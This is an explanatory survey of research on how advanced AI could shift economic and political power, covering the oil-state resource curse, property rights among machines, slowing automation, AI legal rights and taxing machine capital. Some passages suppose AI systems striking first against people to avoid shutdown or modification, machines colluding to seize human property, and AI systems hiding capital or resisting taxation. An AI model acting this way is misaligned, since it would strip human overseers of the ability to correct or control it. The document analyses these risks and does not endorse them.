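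Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy democracy to correct a failing economy moves the problem into politics. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying. And a country that keeps people in charge of its army and administration may fall behind one that doesn't.

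People as a whole could lose control this way even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its operator asked, so methods for making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in the economy's direction. In the more severe one, they can't reliably get food, land or energy.

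*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses mostly on the people who run governments and large companies. They argue that these leaders look after others because it is profitable and because they could lose power if they didn't. If it stopped being profitable, much of modern life would lose its funding. Parents may always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine point out that a government with no use for educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards the revenue mix of an oil state as a sign that the curse had begun.

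This reasoning explains cuts to education better than it explains mass poverty, since governments mostly pay pensions even though they don't expect a return on them.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also expects a human elite to be the main danger. He imagines AI companies merging with the security services of the United States and China. Such a company could stop a country's production by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike does now, so this power would pass from workers to the owners of the machines. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Unlike in most of the growth models, output may shrink in his scenario, partly because people stop learning skills they expect machines to have.

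These accounts agree that people lose influence when others stop needing them, but they disagree about who gains it. Garfinkel, Drago and Laine, and Carvalho describe a human elite in charge, at least at first. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may eventually be no such elite, because executives and ministers who rely on AI for every decision lose control too. Taking power away from a few rich people would therefore help much more under the first three accounts than under Kulveit and colleagues'.

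*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while society is in upheaval. This is a fair objection to any timetable that assumes steady progress, since mass unemployment or political conflict could stop investors from financing new chip factories. It is a weaker objection to the central claim that people lose influence, because an interruption would delay that loss without necessarily preventing it.

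### Democracy in oil states

No country has had a machine-dominated economy, but some governments already get much of their income with little help from their citizens. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies of such countries and concludes that oil makes dictatorships last longer. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 of these studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

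Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it. A change in who controlled the oil money may explain this. During the 1970s, most oil-rich developing countries took over their oil industries from foreign companies, so their rulers could use the revenue to keep taxes low, spend freely and buy off opponents.

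A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. Villagers in the "taxation" condition monitored public officials more closely, while those in the "windfall" condition did not.

Other researchers doubt that oil is to blame. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies confused the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over a much longer period and, by Levi's summary, found that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Ross replies that their result reverses when the years after 1980 are analysed separately, and that part of their analysis left out 51 dictatorships, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Ross is a party to this dispute, but another team confirmed the difference between the two periods.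 According to Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, scholars still don't agree that a general political curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises dictatorships.

If depending on citizens makes governments more democratic, they should become more democratic as their oil production falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' scores on a 100-point index of democracy had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the first ten years,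 while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Following the same countries over time gives better evidence than comparing different countries, though something else could have changed when production peaked.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The evidence on countries that were already democratic is less worrying. Ross finds that studies disagree. Some conclude that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms weaker ones. Masi and Ricciuti, in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 oil countries with similar countries that had no oil boom. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12 oil countries, but not where it had been strong beforehand. A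 study of 1,255 leaders, reported in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, found that oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was weaker.

Norway is the best-known example. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Its national investment fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who finds it hard to judge how far countries without this history could copy Norway.

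Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Much of the rest comes from Norwegians of working age, most of whom have jobs. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large source of independent income, but not whether one would survive if citizens contributed almost nothing.

A machine-dominated economy would differ from an oil state in other ways too. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. Machines could replace the soldiers and officials, and they would keep improving. On the other hand, private companies own today's leading AI systems. Oil did little political harm while foreign companies kept most of the profits, so it may matter whether a government owns the machines or has to tax many separate owners. Private ownership would offer little protection, though,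 if a few owners could buy political influence.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently dictators can treat people they don't need. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the contrast to what each ruler feared. Credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, including Oman, to build welfare states.

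Omanis therefore gained from being dangerous to the ruler, although they were not especially useful to him. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also note that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes.

### Influence that doesn't depend on work

Rich democracies already pay large sums to people whose work has little economic value, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use this to argue that the pessimists may be too fatalistic. They see this support as a stable arrangement among taxpayers. If one rich person refuses to pay, courts funded by everyone else's taxes force that person to. Nobody therefore gains by being the first to stop contributing, whether or not the recipients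 work.

The elderly are an imperfect test, however. Most of them used to work, they vote in large numbers, and younger taxpayers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machine owners in an automated economy would have no such reason to think they might one day need the transfers. The governments that support the elderly also still need the rest of the population. Payments to the elderly show that an individual can keep political influence without being productive, but not that nearly everyone could at once. Trammell and Ho say that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset such an arrangement, which is why some people want citizens to own capital directly.

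Voting rights might also last because no one manages to abolish them. An elite that would never have granted the vote may still find it hard to take away, particularly while courts, officials and soldiers are mostly human. This fits the finding that oil tends to preserve whatever government is already there. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix is moderately hopeful about today's rich democracies. He expects AI to raise social tension, but thinks economic growth and governments' ability to respond may soften the effect.

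Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that many people may have this ability even when few do useful work. They compare power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became sedentary, people who got unfit could go to the gym rather than back to the fields. Societies could similarly design new ways for people to hold power after their labour has lost its value.

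Trammell and Patel want people to have enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to bring down society. It's hard to say what design would achieve this. They mention engineered viruses as an example of the destructive power that AI might spread, and it could end very badly if millions of people had that kind of power. They also accept that a robotic army loyal to a small elite would make revolts much easier to suppress. Their case is strongest while voters can still decide who commands that army.

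### Property rights among machines

Even a person with no political influence could live well on investments if the law protected their property. Jan Kulveit thinks economists take this protection, among other things, for granted. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he criticizes their models for changing a few parameters while leaving the basic structure of society as it is. Property might be insecure if machine workers became able to act for themselves and did not particularly care about people.

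Hanson thinks human property could be safe even when human work is not needed. In *Prefer law to values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so the locals' values matter little as long as prices are low and nobody robs foreigners. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, he expects humans to live comfortably on their savings.

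In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace gives a reason why powerful machines would respect humans' property. If there are many such machines and none is stronger than the rest combined, a group that wants to rob humans has to recruit a majority, and any machine it approaches can report it. If the robbery succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob its weakest members, so any of them might be robbed next.

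A little arithmetic shows how far this protects people. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and the machines seize it and share it out in proportion to what each already has. This multiplies a machine's wealth by 1/(1 − h). But suppose the precedent also creates a probability q that the machine later loses everything in the same way. Its expected wealth is then

(1 − q) / (1 − h)

times what it was, so the robbery pays only if q is less than h. If humans own 1% of everything, even a 2% risk is enough to deter the machines. If humans own 60%, the risk has to be above 60%. On this reasoning, people are safest once they own little, and most exposed if machines become stronger than they are while people still own most things.

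Grace argues that the protection fails if one machine is more powerful than all the others, because it needs no allies, or if three machines together are more powerful than the rest, because they could easily conspire. A sharp line between humans and machines is also dangerous, because machines could then rob all humans without setting a precedent for robbing each other. She therefore thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and part-human machines, all under one set of laws.

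History gives good reason to worry about that line. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights before, sometimes within a few years. Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for his worst case. Colonists relied on property law with one another while they took land from people they did not treat as equals. Taking that land did little to make their own farms less secure, so q in the formula was close to zero.

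A million copies of one AI model, like copies of the same em, might be unusually good at acting together, which would also make conspiracies easier. Grace's argument depends on machines distrusting each other, which is more likely if many developers build them in different ways than if one model runs most of the economy.

People might lose their property without machines breaking any law. If machines wrote the laws or could vote on them, they could impose a heavy tax on land and energy that applied equally to everyone. A robot factory could pay it, but a retired person with a house and garden might not be able to. Hanson's shared law protects people from theft, but less so from legal changes that suit machines.

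People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want, would rather ensure that machines have good values from the start. The philosopher David Chalmers describes an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they build, will keep certain benign values. Hanson responds in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to stay loyal, and that there are many successful examples in history. But those examples involve generations of humans with roughly equal abilities. A contract with a much more capable machine holds only if a court can enforce it against the machine, or if other machines have their own reasons to enforce it.

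Under current law, AI systems can't own anything, so they have no property to lose in a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would lose heavily. An AI system with goals of its own could expect people to shut it down or change it, so it would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose to change these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations do.

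## Steering, slowing and setting the legal terms of automation

Giving machines property rights is one of several policies that would take effect before anyone has to redistribute income. Governments could also influence which machines people invent, limit how fast firms adopt them, or reserve some jobs for humans. If these policies keep wages higher, fewer people will depend on transfers.

### Favouring technologies that need workers

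Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, imagine a government that wants to help workers but can't transfer money to them. If transfers were costless, the government would let firms choose the most productive technology and then redistribute the proceeds. Without transfers, it should accept some loss of output in exchange for technology that raises workers' pay.

One of their examples fits the workshop with ten workers and 30 machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is now 1, so output is

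Y = (K/Φ)^Φ × (L/(1 − Φ))^(1 − Φ)

where Φ, the fraction of tasks that machines do, is also the capital share.

| Tasks machines do | Tables a day | Wage, in tables | Owners' income | Lost from each table owners give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 40.0 | 1.00 | 30.0 | |
| 70% | 39.7 | 1.19 | 27.8 | 12% |
| 60% | 37.9 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 36% |
| 50% | 34.6 | 1.73 | 17.3 | 60% |
| 40% | 30.4 | 1.83 | 12.2 | 82% |

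Without intervention, firms automate 75% of the tasks, because that maximises output. Stopping at 70% reduces output by less than 1% and raises the wage by 19%. In their work on the tax system, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also argue that the last tasks firms automate add little to productivity but still displace workers.

The last column shows when steering beats transfers. In the first step, owners give up 2.18 tables and workers gain 1.92, so 12% of what owners give up is lost. A tax and benefit system that wastes 20% of what it raises would do worse than the first step but better than the second. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) likewise find that steering is worth more when safety nets are less efficient.

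It is hard to tell which inventions help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend AI assistants that make people more productive, but in their model these can lower wages when labour and capital are gross complements. In the workshop with ten hammers, an assistant that lets each worker do the work of two would lower the wage from 0.50 tables to 0.44, because there are too few hammers for the extra labour. Making the hammers twice as good instead would raise the wage to 0.89. With thirty hammers, the same assistant would raise the wage from 1.13 to 1.44. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that ride-hailing apps had the harmful effect on drivers.

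In one case, steering does not reduce output. If specialised workers can bargain for higher pay, a firm may choose a less productive technology simply because it makes them easier to replace. A government that blocked this choice could raise both wages and output, though it would have to recognise the firm's motive from outside.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek discusses who could steer AI. Governments fund a lot of AI research and could ask applicants how their work would affect jobs. They could also tax labour less. Workers' councils could resist technology that mainly makes staff replaceable. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) reports a smaller proposal from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, which is to remove the $5,250 cap on tax-free help with an employee's education.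 Sharfuddin points out that US firms can, by contrast, deduct the cost of an AI system immediately. Removing the cap would be easy to enforce, but it would only matter to firms already undecided between retraining and layoffs.

Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to try to keep labour essential permanently. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of income, wages grow without limit. Whatever it costs to build a machine that fully replaces a person, wages will one day exceed it. Say replacement costs $10 million a year and never gets cheaper. A $60,000 wage reaches that level after 258 years if it grows by 2% a year, but after only 54 years at 10%. From then on, steering would have to work against a profit that grows every year. (The argument doesn't apply to human-intrinsic goods, which no machine can supply at any price.)

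Korinek mostly accepts this, and presents steering as a temporary measure while governments build other ways to distribute income. In the 2026 version of the model, steering at first becomes more valuable as machines devalue labour, because poorer workers need the help more. Past some threshold it becomes less valuable, because even doubling a tiny wage does little to help, and policy should shift to redistribution.

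### What slower automation buys

Slowing automation can help because workers can't change occupation overnight. If 3% of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year and nobody replaces them, it shrinks by 40% in about 17 years without layoffs. If employers need 40% fewer people within four years, they have to lay off more than a quarter of the original workforce. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) show in *Optimal Gradualism* that temporary taxes on a new technology can raise welfare because workers need time to change occupation. Their formulas allow for the possibility that policy affects how hard workers try to move to other jobs.

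A government might want to slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. In Beraja and Zorzi (2023), firms automate too fast because displaced workers can't borrow. A worker who earns $15,000 a year while retraining and $55,000 afterwards would like to spend some of the later income now, but nobody will lend against a job she doesn't have yet. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, she values it 3.7 times as much while retraining as afterwards. Firms ignore this difference because they discount future profits at the market interest rate. Better loans or unemployment benefits would address the problem more directly and leave less reason to slow automation.

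Slowing automation also gives capital time to accumulate. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing the pace of automation from 15% of the remaining tasks a year to 9% would triple long-run wage growth without reducing long-run output growth, although output would be lower along the way. Slowing it further, to 5%, would cut both wage and output growth to 10%. A regulator would therefore have to know the pace below which further slowing reduces long-run growth.

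The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give a rough idea of the cost of slowing automation. If US GDP in 2030 without AI is indexed to 100, it reaches 132 in the extreme scenario and 108 in the substantial one, so a policy that held the economy to the slower path would forgo 24 points. Cognitive workers lose about 12 points in the extreme scenario, so the slowdown would cost about twice as much as compensating them in full. The scenarios also differ in what AI can do, so a real slowdown might cost less. Transfers large enough to compensate these workers would be unprecedented, however, so slowing down looks better the less one trusts governments to make them.

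### Who could enforce a slower pace

A firm that slows down alone loses customers to firms that don't. Anthropic (2026) makes this argument in its June policy framework for the United States and says that rules on the pace of displacement must therefore apply to every firm.

The framework has three tiers. At around 5% unemployment, it proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI but move their workers into substantially different roles. Anthropic notes that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. If disruption exceeds what the economy can absorb, at around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, but it doesn't specify them. The third tier covers unemployment above any historical peak and relies mainly on redistribution. Anthropic expects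 to phase out some of the earlier measures by then, because they could entrench the link between work and income when that link needs to loosen.

Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out. The trigger could easily come too late, since the best time to slow displacement is before it has put one worker in ten out of a job. It might also never come, because in the extreme scenario wages for cognitive work could collapse with hardly any unemployment if pay adjusted at once. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and the labour share, but it doesn't specify what level of either should prompt action.

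Firms could instead try to agree among themselves, but in late 2026 it was in dispute whether antitrust law lets competitors agree to slow AI development. AI companies' leaders had proposed such slowdowns for safety, not to protect wages. Their proposals also concern AI development, while the economic case is for slower adoption, which involves every employer in the country. A law would avoid the antitrust problem because it isn't an agreement between competitors.

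No national law can remove the rivalry between countries. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other limits itself to 15%, the first will be 3.4 times as large as the second after ten years. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and become a military threat to it. The stakes are lower while people still do much of the work, so a country could probably slow down for a few years during that period without serious harm.

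### Jobs reserved for people

A law could also ban machines from certain jobs. For example, it could reserve a tenth of the tasks for people in the workshop with an elasticity of one half, ten workers, and machines that can do every task as well as a person.

| Machines | Tables a day, no law | Tables a day, with the law | Wage, no law | Wage, with the law | Share of no-law output that would pay workers the same |
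| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 900 | 910 | 526 | 1 | 28 | 29% |
| 9,000 | 9,010 | 917 | 1 | 84 | 9% |

With 900 machines, the law multiplies the wage by 28 but cuts output by 42%. Without the law, taxing away 29% of output and giving it to workers would make them just as well off and leave the owners two and a half times as much as they get under the law. The more machines there are, the worse the law compares with such a transfer. In practice, owners would also build fewer machines under the law, because each of 900 machines would earn only 0.28 tables a day instead of 1.

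Enforcement would also get harder. An employer who secretly used a machine for a reserved task would pay 1 table for work that otherwise costs 28, and customers could buy from countries without the law. If customers could do without the reserved work, they would buy less of it, and the wage gain would be much smaller.

Occupational licensing already works somewhat like this wherever only a person can hold the licence. Anthropic's framework reports that about 24% of US workers have a licence or certification, and cites evidence that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a corresponding benefit. Anthropic wants to make licensed occupations easier to enter without weakening the rules on what licensed workers may do.

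Reserving the jobs of soldiers, judges and officials for humans would protect political influence, even if it did little for average pay, because humans in these jobs can refuse to carry out an order. Such a policy would also cover far fewer people than one meant to support the whole workforce, but a country might hesitate to keep its army human while its rivals automate theirs.

### Machines as property or as owners

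Hanson's model allows for machine workers that are owned outright and for autonomous ones that borrow the cost of their own construction. Competition makes the two almost equivalent. At 7% interest, the lifetime earnings of a $1 million machine in his model are worth exactly $1 million today, so an autonomous machine would owe all its earnings to its lenders.

The law matters if it limits what lenders can collect. If every machine may keep half of its pay, investors will build one only if it earns twice as much as they would otherwise require, so once machine workers arrive, human wages are twice what they would have been without the rule. But wages still halve every two years, so the rule delays their fall by only about two years.

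Salib and Goldstein think ownership also affects how well AI systems work. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they compare an economy of company-owned AI systems to serfdom and slavery. They expect future systems to have some goals of their own, so a system that keeps none of its earnings would have no reason to work hard or invent anything. Its owner may also keep it from its most valuable use. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic. And a court can't hold a system to a contract if the system has nothing to lose. They see these as further reasons to grant AI systems property and contract rights, along with the right to sue those who harm them. Developers could still recover their costs through a share of the systems' earnings.

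Their best historical evidence is a study of Russia by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, which found that abolishing serfdom raised GDP by nearly 18%. Whether this carries over to AI depends on whether developers can train systems to work hard without pay. Serf owners couldn't redesign their serfs, and the same doubt applies to Hanson's evidence about slaves. Most of the economic case disappears if training works well, and if it works badly, the case is much stronger but there is also more reason to be nervous about such systems getting rich.

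Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that the wealth would move to the machines by arguing that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If AI systems ended up consuming half of all resources, people would still have more once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise. That would take about nine years if the economy grew 30% a year instead of 20%. But the serfdom estimate is of a single 18% rise in the level of output, which under the same split would leave people with half of 118 instead of all of 100, a loss of 41%.

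The machines' share might not stop at half. If AI rights raised growth from 25% to 30% but the human share shrank by 5% a year, people would fall further each year behind where they would have been without those rights. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AI systems would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. That is weak reassurance, because people can have a comparative advantage and still earn very low wages. Guive Assadi, on episode 48 of AXRP (2026), doesn't assume that machines will want to hire people. He expects humans to live off their investments, which machines would leave alone because seizing them might disrupt capital markets.

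Legislators need not grant AI systems every right at once. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses treating an AI system as a legal person in the way a company is one, so that legislators can choose which rights and duties it has. Deciding what counts as the person is harder. A lender would need to know which of a million copies owed the debt, and even a single running copy may use servers in several countries.

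Salib and Goldstein's other answer to the objection is to tax large fortunes whether humans or AI systems hold them. This would partly work against their argument, since a heavy tax on what machines earn would weaken the incentive the rights are supposed to create. The state would also have to be able to collect the tax from machines even after they hold most of the wealth.

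## Taxing a machine economy

A state that drew its revenue from taxing machines would need a new tax system, because the present one depends on people working. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) quotes Korinek's estimate that roughly two thirds of all income comes from labour and that taxes on this income probably provide more than two thirds of tax revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a government could raise from wages as the labour share falls. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the paper.) As a fraction of output, the maximum is

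s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Labour share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

All US taxes now total about 25% of GDP. If the labour share fell to 10%, even a 95% tax on wages would raise less than half of that. Revenue from wages could still grow in dollars if output grew fast enough, but it would shrink as a share of GDP.

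### Normal returns and rents

Economists usually advise governments to raise most of their revenue from wages and consumption, to spare the normal return to capital, and to tax rents heavily. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs to invest, so taxing it discourages saving, and the saver's loss compounds over time. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40% tax on each year's return cuts the growth rate to 3% and leaves the saver with $243, or 44% less. If capital earned 30% a year, the same tax would leave a saver with 62% less after only ten years.

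A wage tax discourages work, too, but in standard models a government can achieve any given amount of redistribution with less distortion by taxing high earnings than by taxing savings. This argument weakens when few people have earnings. Its current critics include the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who would tax capital income without exempting the normal return.

Rents are different because a tax on them need not change what anyone does. If an acre earns its owner $1,000 a year, an 80% tax leaves $200, and the acre is still there and worth letting. The same holds for profits that a company earns only because it has no competitors. But rents can be hard to recognise. If ten investors each put $100 million into a different AI company and nine lose everything, the tenth has to get back $1 billion for the group to break even. A tax official who looks only at the winner would see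 a huge rent, even though the investors as a group made no profit.

### From wages to consumption

In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, machines do nearly all the work, but people still own the machines and consume what they make. The government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Over a lifetime, with future amounts discounted to today's value, a household that pays a consumption tax at rate c can afford

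(1 + c) × consumption = existing wealth + wages

Dividing both sides by 1 + c shows that the tax has the same effect as taking a fraction c/(1 + c) of the household's wages and of the wealth it already has. A 25% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20% wage tax plus a one-time levy of 20% on existing wealth.

A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving as long as the rate stays constant. With a 25% tax, a household with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now. If it instead saves the money for a year at 10% interest, it can buy $88 worth, so it still gains 10% by waiting. A 20% tax on interest would cut that gain to 8%.

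Once wages disappear, only the levy on existing wealth remains, and nobody can go back and save less to avoid it. The table shows what two households consume, as multiples of the average, if the government returns all the revenue in equal payments. Without the tax, one household could spend ten times the average from its capital, while the other owns nothing.

| Consumption tax | Rich household | Household with no capital |
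| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 900% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In theory, the government can get as close to equality as it likes by raising the consumption tax rate, but people would evade a 900% tax or do things for themselves that they now pay for, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect taxing different goods at different rates to become more useful. If consumption taxes reach a practical limit, they would also accept some tax on the normal return on capital.

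Replacing all current US taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, compared with 31% for a flat tax on personal income. That rate would cover only current government spending, with nothing extra for people who had lost their wages. The change might not be very disruptive, since many countries already have large value-added taxes and US retirement accounts exempt the return on savings from tax.

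### Harvesting machine capital

A consumption tax collects only a small share of output if most output never reaches human consumers. In the second stage, AI systems might use most output for their own goals, or a few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest it. If consumers spend only 5% of output, a 100% consumption tax takes half of that spending, or 2.5% of output.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose machines own all the capital, K. After they have spent what they want on their own goals, the capital they have left, including the year's earnings, is G times what they started with. The government takes a fraction τ of it and gives it to people to consume:

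human consumption = τGK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)GK

People's satisfaction is the logarithm of their consumption, so doubling it is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. They value satisfaction a year from now at β times satisfaction today. Adding up all future years gives

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + terms that don't depend on τ

The first term rises with the tax rate because people get a larger slice every year. The second falls because the capital grows more slowly. The total is highest when a slightly higher rate would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

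1/τ = β / ((1 − β)(1 − τ)), which gives τ = 1 − β

If people discount the future by 4% a year, β is 0.96 and the best tax rate is 4%.

The tax takes 4% of the machines' capital and earnings together, so it is much heavier than a 4% income tax. If machines start with $100 trillion and G is 1.2, the tax raises $4.8 trillion in the first year, which is 24% of that year's $20 trillion gain. The table shows what people would receive at different rates, in trillions of dollars.

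| Yearly tax rate | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.4 | 12 | 311 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 335 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25 | 95 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 16 | 7 |

If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the 4% result doesn't depend on how productive the machines are. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting to consume, but it also makes people richer later, when extra consumption matters less to them, and these two effects cancel exactly. The second effect is stronger if people care more about evening out consumption over time. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, where capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is then about 11%. The same formula gives 20% when growth is 50%. The 4% figure is therefore best treated as a simple benchmark.

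The model also assumes that machines spend the same fraction on their own goals whatever the tax rate, and that they never hide capital or resist taxation. Weinzierl (2025), responding to an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let themselves be taxed at all. If the model is changed so that people have a 5% chance each year of permanently losing the power to tax, and consider only the years before that happens, β falls to about 0.91 and the best tax rate rises to about 9%. A government that doubts its future power over machines should therefore tax them more now.

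### Robots, chips, tokens and land

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for every level of US government, without recommending any one of them. Progressives in Congress have proposed taxes on everything from AI tokens (the small units of text or other data that models process) to the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood sort such proposals by what they tax.

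| Tax on | What it taxes | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens and digital services that consumers buy | Consumption | Stage one |
| Robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption | Stage one |
| Chips and data centres | Capital that firms can build more of | Mainly stage two |
| Robots | Capital that firms can build more of | Mainly stage two |
| Land, radio spectrum, orbital slots | Rent | Both stages |
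| Monopoly profits | Rent | Both stages |

They would exempt tokens that businesses use. If a drug company designs medicines with AI, a tax on its tokens might push it towards a slower method that uses more resources. Taxing the medicine when somebody buys it raises money without affecting how the company makes it. Growiec and colleagues would also separate hardware from the AI software that runs on it. Software costs almost nothing to reproduce, unlike hardware, so a larger part of its earnings may be rent.

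Token taxes have the most political momentum. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly if AI caused mass unemployment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, rates them as easy to audit and less likely to hold back innovation than a tax on computing operations. But a token is a poor measure of value. If a developer does the same job with half the tokens, a fixed tax per token raises half as much revenue. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

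Unlike a tax on profits, a tax on machines can change a firm's decision to automate. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $110 with machines and $100 with workers. A 30% profits tax leaves it with $77 if it uses machines and $70 if it uses workers, so it still automates. A $15 tax on the machines cuts the profit from using them to $95, so it keeps the workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves more generally that a proportional tax on profits doesn't affect the firm's decision, whereas a charge for each task that the firm automates does. A government that wants to slow automation therefore needs to tax automation itself, while one that only wants revenue would do better to tax profits.

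The advice against taxing AI in stage one has exceptions. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which they would have good reason to do in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030. Governments may also want AI companies to pay for harm they cause, which is a separate aim from replacing lost revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to match particular taxes to particular harms.

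A land tax can't raise enough revenue, though land otherwise seems ideal to tax because nobody can stop producing it or move it abroad. Trammell and Patel point out that nobody will want to own land if the tax on it exceeds the rent. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so even taking all of it would raise, as a share of the economy, only a fifth of what US taxes raise now.

Taxing the profits from AI models might raise more. In Wossnig's simulation, competition eventually removes any return on chips and robots beyond what investors need. The only lasting surplus is the markup that the AI model's owner charges, which Wossnig sets, for illustration, at a quarter of the value added in AI-driven cognitive work. However, this markup is also the income that a company can most easily book in another country.

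### The case for taxing capital anyway

Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. They still want a progressive tax on capital, because the consumption tax wouldn't stop a few people from owning nearly everything.

With a constant consumption tax and the same saving, the family whose capital earned 7% would still go from 10 times as wealthy as the family earning 5% to 26 times in 50 years. A yearly capital tax that took two percentage points from the richer family's return would hold the ratio at 10.

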